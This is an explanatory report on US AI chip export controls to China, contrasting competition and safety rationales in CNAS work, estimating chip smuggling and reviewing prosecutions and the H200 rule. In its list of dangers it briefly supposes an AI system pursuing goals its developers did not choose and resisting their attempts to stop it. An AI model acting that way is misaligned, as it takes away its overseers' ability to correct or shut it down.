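# Safety and Competition as Reasons for AI Chip Export Controls in the Work of the Center for a New American Security

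## US limits on AI chips for China and the two reasons given for them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, have argued since 2023 that the government should tighten these limits and enforce them better. They argue that the limits keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that they slow the spread of AI capabilities that could do great harm. These two reasons usually support the same rule, and writers often give them together, but some policies would serve one aim at the expense of the other.

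### AI chips and the agency that controls them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. The best known are from the American company Nvidia, whose H100 and H200 come up throughout the debate. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training builds a model from data by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

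Developers train frontier models, the most capable models of their day, by linking thousands of chips in a data centre and dividing the work among them, because no single chip can do it all. Each chip processes its share of the data, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and sends the result to the others so that all of them stay in step. A slow connection between chips therefore holds up the whole cluster. Slow memory does too, because even a fast processor sits idle until its data arrives. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from CSIS, another Washington think tank, adds that a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this is much less efficient. Compute, the total computing power that a developer can bring together, is what ultimately matters, and it depends on the number of chips as well as their speed.

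Advanced chips are also well suited to government controls because a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries dominate their design, the software used to design them and the machines used to make them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses but also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and companies must apply for a licence to send them to restricted destinations. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that need special permission to receive American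 technology. For the most sensitive cases, BIS starts from a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice. Under case-by-case review, officials are free to approve an application. The chip rules also apply to chips that foreign firms make with US technology.

The agency is small for the job. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper, reports a yearly budget of $191 million and six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what those officers can investigate inside China.

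### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers and equipment for making its own advanced chips. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau said China was using such technology to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Six days later, officials at a public briefing gave a second reason. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), they tied the rules to a recent speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, and to the goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

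Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with connections slowed to just below the legal limit. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap by dropping connection speed as a criterion and adding a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries so that Chinese buyers could not order through a neighbour. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) presented the update as a response to China's military modernisation. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed to a more specific concern in the rules' preambles, that frontier AI could lead to better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction.

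Nvidia redesigned its chips again to produce the H20, a cut-down H100 suited to inference. It could be sold to China until April 2025, when the second Trump administration restricted it along with AMD's comparable MI308. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the H20's fast connections had raised worries about its use in supercomputers. In August 2025 BIS approved both chips for sale to China, on terms that would give the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the government expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Some Chinese customers had licences by then, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under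 them.

In December 2025 President Trump loosened the limits further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200. On 15 January 2026 BIS moved that chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

In November 2026 the US tightened its controls again, this time on remote access, the use of chips over the internet without possessing them. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but the government never enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim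 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the four years as an expansion of controls "in fits and starts".

### CNAS and its authors

Much of the CNAS work on chips comes from its Technology and National Security Program, whose stated purpose is to help American and allied policymakers "responsibly win and manage the great power competition with China" over new technologies. This wording emphasizes competition, though "responsibly" leaves room for other concerns. The program also lists technology-related risks to security and democratic values among its subjects.

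A separate effort, the AI Safety and Stability Project, draws on several parts of CNAS. Grunewald and Fist describe it alongside the Technology Program at the front of their smuggling paper. Its work includes "anticipating and mitigating catastrophic AI failures", improving how the US Defense Department tests AI, and studying how China and Russia make decisions about AI and stability. It also covers compute governance, the use of control over computing power to shape how AI develops. Chip export controls are a form of compute governance, so they fall under both the project and the Technology Program.

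Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the paper, also have ties outside CNAS. Grunewald, a former software engineer, researches compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Fist is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress. They acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded much research on AI risk. These ties and the funding make it likely that the two had safety concerns in mind, but they do not establish that the paper's argument rests on those concerns. CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control over what it publishes.

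CNAS "does not take institutional positions on policy issues", and its publications reflect only their authors' views. People who have written or spoken on chips for CNAS include Janet Egan, Geoffrey Gertz, Emily Kilcrease, Vivek Chilukuri and Liza Tobin, who was a China director at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden. They may disagree with one another, or with Grunewald and Fist. *Sharper* (2025), which gathers CNAS's chip work for general readers, opens with the competition between the United States and China and introduces Egan's report as a case for controls that preserve "America's AI leadership". This editor's introduction shows how CNAS presents the subject to the public, but it is weaker evidence of why any one author holds a view.

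### Two rationales and three dangers

The competition rationale for chip controls is that they keep the United States ahead of China, so their success depends on the size of the gap between the two countries. The safety rationale is that the controls delay or prevent dangerous AI capabilities. By that standard, success depends on what anyone can do with AI, regardless of who leads.

The competition and safety rationales can lead to opposite judgments of the same change in compute. Suppose, hypothetically, that American developers have 100 units of compute and Chinese developers have 20. If both sides double their compute, the ratio remains five to one and the gap grows from 80 units to 160. This is not a problem under the competition rationale, and the American position may even have improved, but safety may be worse because both countries can now train models that were beyond them before.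 If both sides instead halved their compute, the American lead would shrink to 40 units, but the most dangerous models would take longer to develop.

"Dangerous capabilities" covers three rather different dangers, and chip controls bear on each in a different way.

- **Deliberate use by a hostile state.** A government uses AI to build weapons, attack networks or spy. This is the danger that US rules describe most fully. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which writes "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout because of an executive order, lists more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". Denying chips to the state in question acts on this danger directly.

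- **Misuse by criminals or terrorists.** A small group uses a model to help make a pathogen, say, or to break into a hospital's computers. Such a group is unlikely to train a frontier model of its own. The worry about Chinese chips is indirect: a Chinese company might train a powerful open-weight model, one whose parameters it publishes, and anyone could then run and alter it.

- **Accidents and loss of control.** Here nobody intends the harm. A system might fail in a critical role, or pursue goals that its developers did not choose and resist their attempts to stop it. The developer's nationality gives no protection against this, and a limit on China's chips leaves American developers as free as before. Accidents do not appear among the harms that BIS lists in the remote access rule, and the statutory definition of dual-use items has no category for them either. In the CNAS material the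 nearest match is the Safety and Stability Project's interest in catastrophic failures.

The two reasons are hardest to tell apart when the danger comes from a hostile state. In June 2023 CNAS posted the opening of *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), a Foreign Policy commentary that cited reports that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was among the blacklisted bodies obtaining restricted chips. The commentary argued that better enforcement could put up barriers to "a new generation of dangerous military applications". This can be read as a point about competition, since American forces are relatively stronger if China cannot build such weapons, or as a point about safety, since nuclear weapons are no less dangerous when both sides have them. If every military argument counted as a safety argument, so would almost any case for export controls, back to the press release of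 October 2022, but counting them all as competition would leave out the danger that the rules put first.

One way to distinguish safety reasons from competition reasons is by the harm an author names. An August commentary in The Wall Street Journal (2025), which CNAS also posted, warned that American permissiveness was bringing Xi Jinping closer to his goal of replacing Nvidia. That harm is a competitive loss, because a rival would gain technological independence. A warning about engineered pathogens or uncontrollable systems would be a safety reason.

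How an author measures the success of export controls can show whether competition or safety matters more to them. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute rather than CNAS, called compute the likely "decisive factor" in the contest with China and welcomed the fact that Chinese chips were falling further behind. Both claims compare the two countries, and neither depends on the harm a model could do. Other measures are less informative. For example, the number of smuggled chips in China matters equally to someone who wants a wider US lead and to someone who wants fewer dangerous models.

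The best evidence of whether an author relies on safety or competition is the policy they will accept when the two aims conflict. An author relies on competition if they would sell China a dangerous amount of compute as long as American firms gained more from the sale, and on safety if they would accept a smaller American lead to slow progress toward dangerous systems everywhere. If an author discusses only cases where the same rule serves both aims, a reader cannot tell which aim the author would put first.

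## How chips are smuggled and how CNAS authors estimated the number

Chip controls can serve either aim only if they keep chips out of China. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist argued that smuggling had probably grown large enough to undermine the controls, and estimated that about 140,000 banned AI chips entered the country in 2024. Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so they based the estimate on press reports, online listings and their own judgement of how smugglers work. Later researchers have built on their figure.

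### Two routes through third countries

Nvidia typically sells its AI chips to companies such as Supermicro, which assemble them into servers. The servers go to AI developers and cloud companies, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers, so Nvidia and the server maker may not know who ends up with the chips. Smugglers exploit this by buying chips in a third country, usually in East or Southeast Asia, and sending them to China.

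In the first route Grunewald and Fist describe, smugglers set up shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, and place fairly small orders with resellers in several countries. They relabel the goods as something not subject to export controls and ship them to trading companies in China. Some Chinese sellers told reporters about shipments labeled as tea or toys. Setting up a shell company takes a few thousand dollars and hours or days, while investigators may need years to expose it.

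The second route uses a real cloud company as a front. The company rents computing power to customers, which gives it a reason to buy chips in bulk directly from Nvidia or a server maker. It keeps some of the chips and sends the rest to China. Demand for cloud services is growing in South and Southeast Asia, so a large order from there might not look suspicious.

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, an earlier study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated that the expense of running many shell companies would leave Chinese buyers with about 20 percent less performance per dollar than other buyers. The loss would be only about 3 percent through cloud fronts, but sellers vet bulk buyers more strictly. Both figures assume that smugglers break even and are very uncertain.

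The Information reported an unusually large case of smuggling through a shell company. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, then Nvidia's most advanced AI chip, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company, with a local website and email address, to hide that the buyer was Chinese. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia inspected the site. An order of that size triggered a mandatory on-site inspection, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The chips left for China some weeks later.

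The Information's reporters interviewed smugglers, Nvidia employees and distributors, and used purchase documents. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Gregory Allen described what appears to be the same investigation. He said it covered eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At the Malaysian price of about $50,000 a chip, eight such deals would come to at least 16,000 chips. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024.

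### The forecasts of October 2023

Fist and Grunewald published their first CNAS paper on the subject, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), just before that change. They had little evidence beyond reports of small underground markets in Shenzhen and a video of someone who seemed to have obtained four H100s illegally. They guessed that the number of controlled chips entering China in 2023 would be in the hundreds, and plausibly in the low thousands.

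Their larger estimates assumed that smugglers linked to China set out to smuggle on a large scale while US enforcement stayed at roughly its current funding. Under those conditions, they estimated that smugglers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, although simulated results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Grunewald and Fist later recalled that, for 2024, they had put the chance of more than 12,500 chips at 50 percent. They presented these estimates mainly as an indication that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible".

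The earlier study by Grunewald and Aird gives separate estimates for the two routes in 2025, under a similar condition. Shell companies would bring in about 1,500 chips (95 percent interval 10 to 190,000) and cloud fronts about 14,000 (900 to 210,000). Their overall estimate was 5,500 chips, partly because they suspected that smuggling large numbers is harder than it seems to outsiders. The intervals are so wide that almost any later discovery would have been consistent with the forecast.

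### How the estimate for 2024 works

By June 2025 reporters had described deals of hundreds and thousands of chips, so Grunewald and Fist no longer had to assume that smugglers would try. Instead, they estimated how much smuggling had happened in 2024. As before, they used a Monte Carlo simulation, a standard method for calculating with uncertain inputs. Each input gets a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The computer picks a random value from each range and calculates a total, then repeats this many times. The totals show which outcomes are likely and which are possible but rare.

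The model has five main inputs, two for shell companies and three for cloud fronts.

| Route | Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Sellers of banned chips in China | 38 to 150 | About 70 sellers advertising online in mid-2024, with room for half or double that number |
| Shell companies | Chips per seller each month | 17 to 1,000 | Press reports of sales and order sizes |
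| Cloud fronts | Companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 | About ten suitable providers in each of four Southeast Asian countries, at most a quarter of them smuggling |
| Cloud fronts | Chips each front buys in a year | 10,000 to 100,000 | Orders of around 100,000 or more had attracted press coverage |
| Cloud fronts | Share of those chips sent to China | 40 to 99 percent | A judgement about how empty a data centre can be before someone notices |

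For shell companies, each round multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells per month, then by twelve. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month per seller, which gives 117,000 chips a year. For cloud fronts, each round multiplies the number of companies by the number of chips each one buys and the share it sends on. The lowest values give 4,000 chips and the highest give 990,000.

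Grunewald and Fist then weighted the routes by how likely they thought smugglers were to have used them in 2024. They gave a 75 percent chance to shell companies being the only major route, because the press reports were overwhelmingly about them, and a 20 percent chance to both routes being used at once. The remaining 5 percent covers the possibility that this picture is wrong, which they modeled as noise spread across many possible outcomes.

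The combined simulation results range from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI gives the middle 90 percent of results as 17,000 to 772,000.

### Testing the estimate

The estimate depends most on how many chips each seller sells, because the highest value for that input is nearly 60 times the lowest. The range for the number of sellers is much narrower, with a ratio of about four. In their methods appendix, Grunewald and Fist give about 200 chips a year as the average per seller in press reports, but puzzlingly use almost the same figure, 17 a month, as the bottom of their range. If 75 sellers averaged 200 chips a year, the total would be 15,000, about a tenth of the published median.

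They went higher because some sellers are far larger than the average. Reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and more professional smugglers may have escaped notice. They also recognise that big deals are more likely to make the news than small ones, which biases the evidence upward. Both points are fair, but there are no data to determine how to balance them, and the median depends heavily on that choice.

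Epoch AI later also changed how the model handles sellers' volumes. In the CNAS version, each round draws one average volume and applies it to every seller, as if they all had a good or bad year together. Epoch AI considers the resulting range unrealistically wide. In its own version, sellers' volumes vary partly with the market and partly from seller to seller.

The count of sellers is based partly on online advertisements. The Wall Street Journal had identified about 70 sellers in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist searched for H100 and H200 products on the forum Baidu Tieba and the marketplaces JD.com and Taobao, and found 132 listings. Of these, 57 were for servers, which typically hold eight chips, and 75 were for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those offering servers and 400 for those offering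 cards. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings of each type gives a total of about 98,000 chips, which is probably how they arrived at an implied stock of around 100,000 in December 2024.

That total could be too high, because some listings may be fake or offer counterfeits, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge, and several sellers could be advertising the same chips from one supplier. It could also miss the largest deals, which would probably never appear on a public forum. Grunewald and Fist describe the stock data as "patchy and likely unreliable" and reasonably treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. The 100,000 figure is a poor check on the model's median because the model's seller count draws on the same kind of advertisements.

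Other evidence suggests that the trade is substantial but does not establish its size. One Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. Buyers reportedly waited weeks rather than months for smuggled chips, which suggests that supply was not especially tight. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States, but Epoch AI suggests that they could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

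The two authors also express their confidence inconsistently. In one passage they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, but elsewhere they call a total above 100,000 "more likely than not". The second wording fits their model better. If the results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median and range that Epoch AI reports imply about a 60 percent chance of more than 100,000 chips.

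They also warn that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, so the model probably understates the difficulties, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could instead be too low if cloud fronts were used more in 2024 than the press had noticed, because the model's weights give that route only a 20 percent chance.

The first CNAS paper's figure of 12,500 chips is a forecast about a hypothetical smuggling campaign, while the second paper's 140,000 is an extrapolation from reported cases, so together they do not show that smuggling grew elevenfold. The biggest change was in the authors' view of shell companies. In 2023 Grunewald expected them to supply far fewer chips than cloud fronts, but in the 2025 model they account for most of the total.

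### The share of China's compute

To judge how much the smuggling mattered, Grunewald and Fist compared it with the other AI compute that China acquired in 2024. In their median case, smuggled chips provided 10 percent of the new capacity for training (with a range of 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent for inference (1 to 30 percent).

Most of the rest came from Nvidia's H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China legally that year. Many of the Ascend chips contained parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Outside analysts thought TSMC had supplied enough for between 750,000 and 1.125 million Ascend 910C processors, and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, produced more. The smuggled share is smaller for inference because the H20 is well suited to that work. The calculation assumes that an H20 reaches 80 percent of its theoretical speed in inference and an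 H100 only 12 percent.

These shares are more useful than the raw count to someone concerned with competition, because they indicate how much of China's new compute depended on smuggling. Someone concerned with safety would also want to know who holds the chips, because several thousand can train a large model in one data centre but not easily when scattered among small buyers. The CNAS model estimates a national total, not how the chips are distributed among buyers.

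### Replies from Nvidia

Grunewald and Fist note that Nvidia responded to press reports of smuggling by saying it required customers and partners to "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions". Nvidia has also argued that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". This argument has some merit, because widespread smuggling could prompt the US government to extend the ban to the countries that smugglers use, and Nvidia would lose legal sales there. Supermicro has said that it follows all US export requirements.

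Grunewald and Fist think the law gives exporters a conflicting incentive. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so a company that carries out the required checks has little reason to find out more about where its chips go. Neither company's reply, as Grunewald and Fist report it, gives a competing estimate of how many chips were smuggled.

### The figure of 450,000

A larger number began to circulate in 2026. That October, Emily Tavenner reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that smugglers had moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. She was writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and attributed the figure only to "one estimate".

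Two published totals would fit Tavenner's number. Epoch AI estimated 466,000 chips through the end of 2025. It also reported an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that H100-equivalents measure computing power by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by an H100's, so one newer, faster chip counts as several. Epoch AI is the more likely source, because Tavenner wrote of chips and her interview with the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise names Epoch AI and CNAS as the groups that had modelled the total. If she took the number from ChinaTalk, she treated a measure of computing power as a count of chips.

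The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison, in thousands, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. The medians for single years don't necessarily add up to the median for both years combined.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, chips | 136 (17 to 772) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk, chips | none | 216 (123 to 388) | none |
| Epoch AI, chips | 169 (66 to 440) | 280 (110 to 751) | 466 (211 to 1,086) |
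| ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | none | 312 (176 to 565) | 452 (194 to 1,300) |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 159 (64 to 419) | 480 (189 to 1,289) | 663 (294 to 1,593) |

These numbers are close, but they are not independent. Zakaria projected forward from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI based half of its model on sales inside China, and for that half it reused the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and, for the most part, the volume each one sold. Grunewald and Fist also commented on Epoch AI's work. Some of the agreement between Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 chips for 2024 and the CNAS estimate of 136,000 therefore comes from shared assumptions.

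The other half of Epoch AI's model is a better check because it starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Its researchers listed alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Their median estimate was about 530,000, compared with about 700,000 from the evidence on sales. Combining the two estimates gave the overall figure of about 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI compute.

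This result depends heavily on the allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and the press had found about a quarter of the total, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced its choice of a quarter. Feldgoise made a similar point to Tavenner, comparing smuggling to an iceberg whose hidden part could be 50 or 90 percent of the whole. The true number would be twice what investigators have found in the first case and ten times in the second.

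The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in spring 2025, according to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025). The newspaper drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Epoch AI converts that sum to about 24,000 chips. Quartz also reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Those plans are evidence that the firms wanted the chips and had some confidence they could get them, but the firms may not have had them.

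### The prosecutions of 2026

In the largest criminal case, the US Justice Department charged several people in March 2026, including Supermicro employees, with diverting Nvidia technology to China. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to an intermediary that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth of these servers reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI counts the case as about 80,000 chips, but allows that only half of the servers may have arrived.

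A second large group of chips involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia checked its data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might have gone to China or might be somewhere Nvidia did not look, and Epoch AI's estimate of how many were diverted ranges from none to all of them. Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. By contrast, the list's figure of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global comes from a plea deal.

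If the allegations hold up, they support the second route more strongly than the weights in the CNAS model would suggest. Megaspeed was a working cloud company that bought chips in bulk, as Grunewald and Fist had imagined. If all 50,000 missing chips went to China, about 37 percent of the company's imports ended up there, slightly below the 40 percent they took as a minimum. But much of the alleged smuggling took place in 2025, so it is less relevant to their estimate for 2024 than to the projections that followed.

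### Megaspeed and the hearings of December 2026

Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed comes from its early history. Chris McGuire, a technology analyst, recounts it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, relying largely on reporting by The New York Times. In October 2023 the US government extended its controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. About three weeks later, a newly formed Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which it could receive without a licence because on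 paper it was Singaporean.

The relevant allegation about Megaspeed is that chips physically moved to China. Having a Chinese customer was not smuggling in itself, because Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad at the time. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimates.

US authorities sought records on Megaspeed from Nvidia in late 2024, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security requested a broad set of sales records, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list that June. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

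Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that the company's checks on its customer Megaspeed had raised no "red flags". *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Megaspeed had no revenue at the time and its ownership was unclear. Teter later supported the decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. His account is consistent with Nvidia not knowing about smuggling, but it shows that a buyer had to prove little to pass the company's checks.

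Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appeared before members of the House and Senate in the first week of December. Reports differ on his position because it changed twice in November. On 12 November, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the board voted unanimously on 23 November to bring him back, and Nvidia confirmed that he had returned to all three posts. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that President Trump welcomed the decision but wanted the company to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

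At the public Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smugglers. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for the companies his customers sold to. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he did not give a number. McGuire considered that number the most important thing the hearings could have established. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to trace shipments to individual data centres, which would replace much of the guesswork in the existing estimates.

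On 8 December the Justice Department added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, as a defendant in the case it had filed in March. It alleges that Shao financed Megaspeed's purchase of servers with Nvidia chips, helped arrange their shipment to China and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for. Scribner (2026) reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the recipients allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. One of the original defendants is awaiting trial, and the department describes Shao and another defendant as fugitives. The department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

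In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Supermicro case as separate buyers with separate suppliers, and added their chips together. Prosecutors' new charges connect Megaspeed to the same case, so some servers may have been counted twice.

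## How chip limits are meant to keep the United States ahead

Under the competition rationale, export controls are meant to keep the United States ahead by limiting how many chips Chinese developers can get. With fewer chips, they can train fewer and smaller models and serve fewer users. Their models then fall further behind American ones and give Beijing less military and economic advantage. Smuggling undermines this argument by adding to China's supply. The argument can also fail if Chinese developers learn to do as much with fewer chips or if China makes enough of its own.

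### From compute to national advantage

In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan, deputy director of CNAS's Technology and National Security Program, focuses on compute partly because governments can control chips more easily than algorithms and know-how.

Egan expects the country with the most compute to train the most advanced systems, deploy them most widely and run the most experiments. Deployment depends on compute because a model uses it every time it answers a question, so a country with an excellent model but few chips can make only limited use of that model. Experiments lead to better methods, which make the next model stronger. Egan therefore expects a "self-reinforcing cycle" that makes it increasingly difficult for other countries to catch up.

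She gives less support for the claim that better models increase national power. Her introduction cites a growing consensus in Washington that the leader in AI will make scientific breakthroughs, gain military and intelligence capabilities and become more competitive economically. This consensus explains why policymakers care about the lead, but it is weak evidence of how much a country would gain from a given lead.

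Egan lists three objectives for US policy, all concerning America's position relative to its rivals. The United States should keep the most advanced AI training at home and in its closest allies. It should prevent China from using American and allied compute to gain "meaningful military or strategic advantages" or to strengthen authoritarian regimes. It should also become other countries' preferred AI partner and draw "swing states" closer. To achieve the third objective, Egan wants the United States to export more compute to friendly countries, as long as it stays below the frontier. She objects to who would hold the chips and has no general wish to reduce their number.

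Other CNAS texts rest on the same reasoning. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (January 2026), by Egan and CNAS research associate James Sanders, analyzes the Trump administration's decision to allow some sales. It calls strong chip controls "the surest path to ensuring the United States leads the global AI transition". *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage*, which Egan wrote with Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri, has a similar aim in its title.

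### DeepSeek and the effect of better methods

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, released a little more than four months earlier. Critics of the export controls saw this as a sign that the controls had failed, because a company with limited access to American chips had nearly caught up.

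Egan replies that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, but more compute is still an advantage. She cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 80 units of compute would take only 10 units two years later. American developers can make the same savings, and with more chips they can build a stronger model, serve more users or run more experiments. Egan adds that advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more compute.

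This is a good answer to the claim that compute no longer matters, but it does not explain why R1 followed o1 so quickly. Egan reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how. It may have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or its staff may have picked up ideas in conversations at Silicon Valley parties. If DeepSeek distilled o1, it benefited from compute that OpenAI had already used, and a limit on chips could not have prevented that. Egan argues for concentrating on compute because knowledge is hard to contain. That difficulty is also a reason to expect a smaller gap between the two countries' models than between their stocks of chips.

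R1 was also an early test of the controls, because Nvidia could sell China the H800, only slightly weaker than its best chip, until October 2023. Egan predicted in July 2025 that the gap in capabilities "should widen" if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. Six months later, Egan and Sanders noted that Chinese AI companies described the chip shortage as the main bottleneck to their progress. These companies know their constraints better than outsiders do, but those hoping to buy more chips have some reason to stress the shortage.

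### What the January 2026 rule allowed

The H200 rule tested this reasoning because it allowed China to buy a large but limited number of good chips. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026 for chips below certain limits on memory and processing power. The next day President Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on two of these chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

In practice, this import tariff is a charge on exports to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, and the government collects the 25 percent tariff when they do. Egan and Sanders suggest that this arrangement may be a way around the constitutional restrictions on taxing exports.

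The rule also sets a cap for each type of chip. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number that buyers have bought for use in the United States. Egan and Sanders estimated that number from Epoch AI's sales data. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024, so they put its share at 2 million. The United States had most of the AI compute outside China, and on that basis they assumed that American buyers took 85 percent of the H200s. The cap then follows:

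2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

AMD had sold enough MI325Xs to equal another 97,000 H200s in computing power. Including them gives a total in H200-equivalents:

(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents

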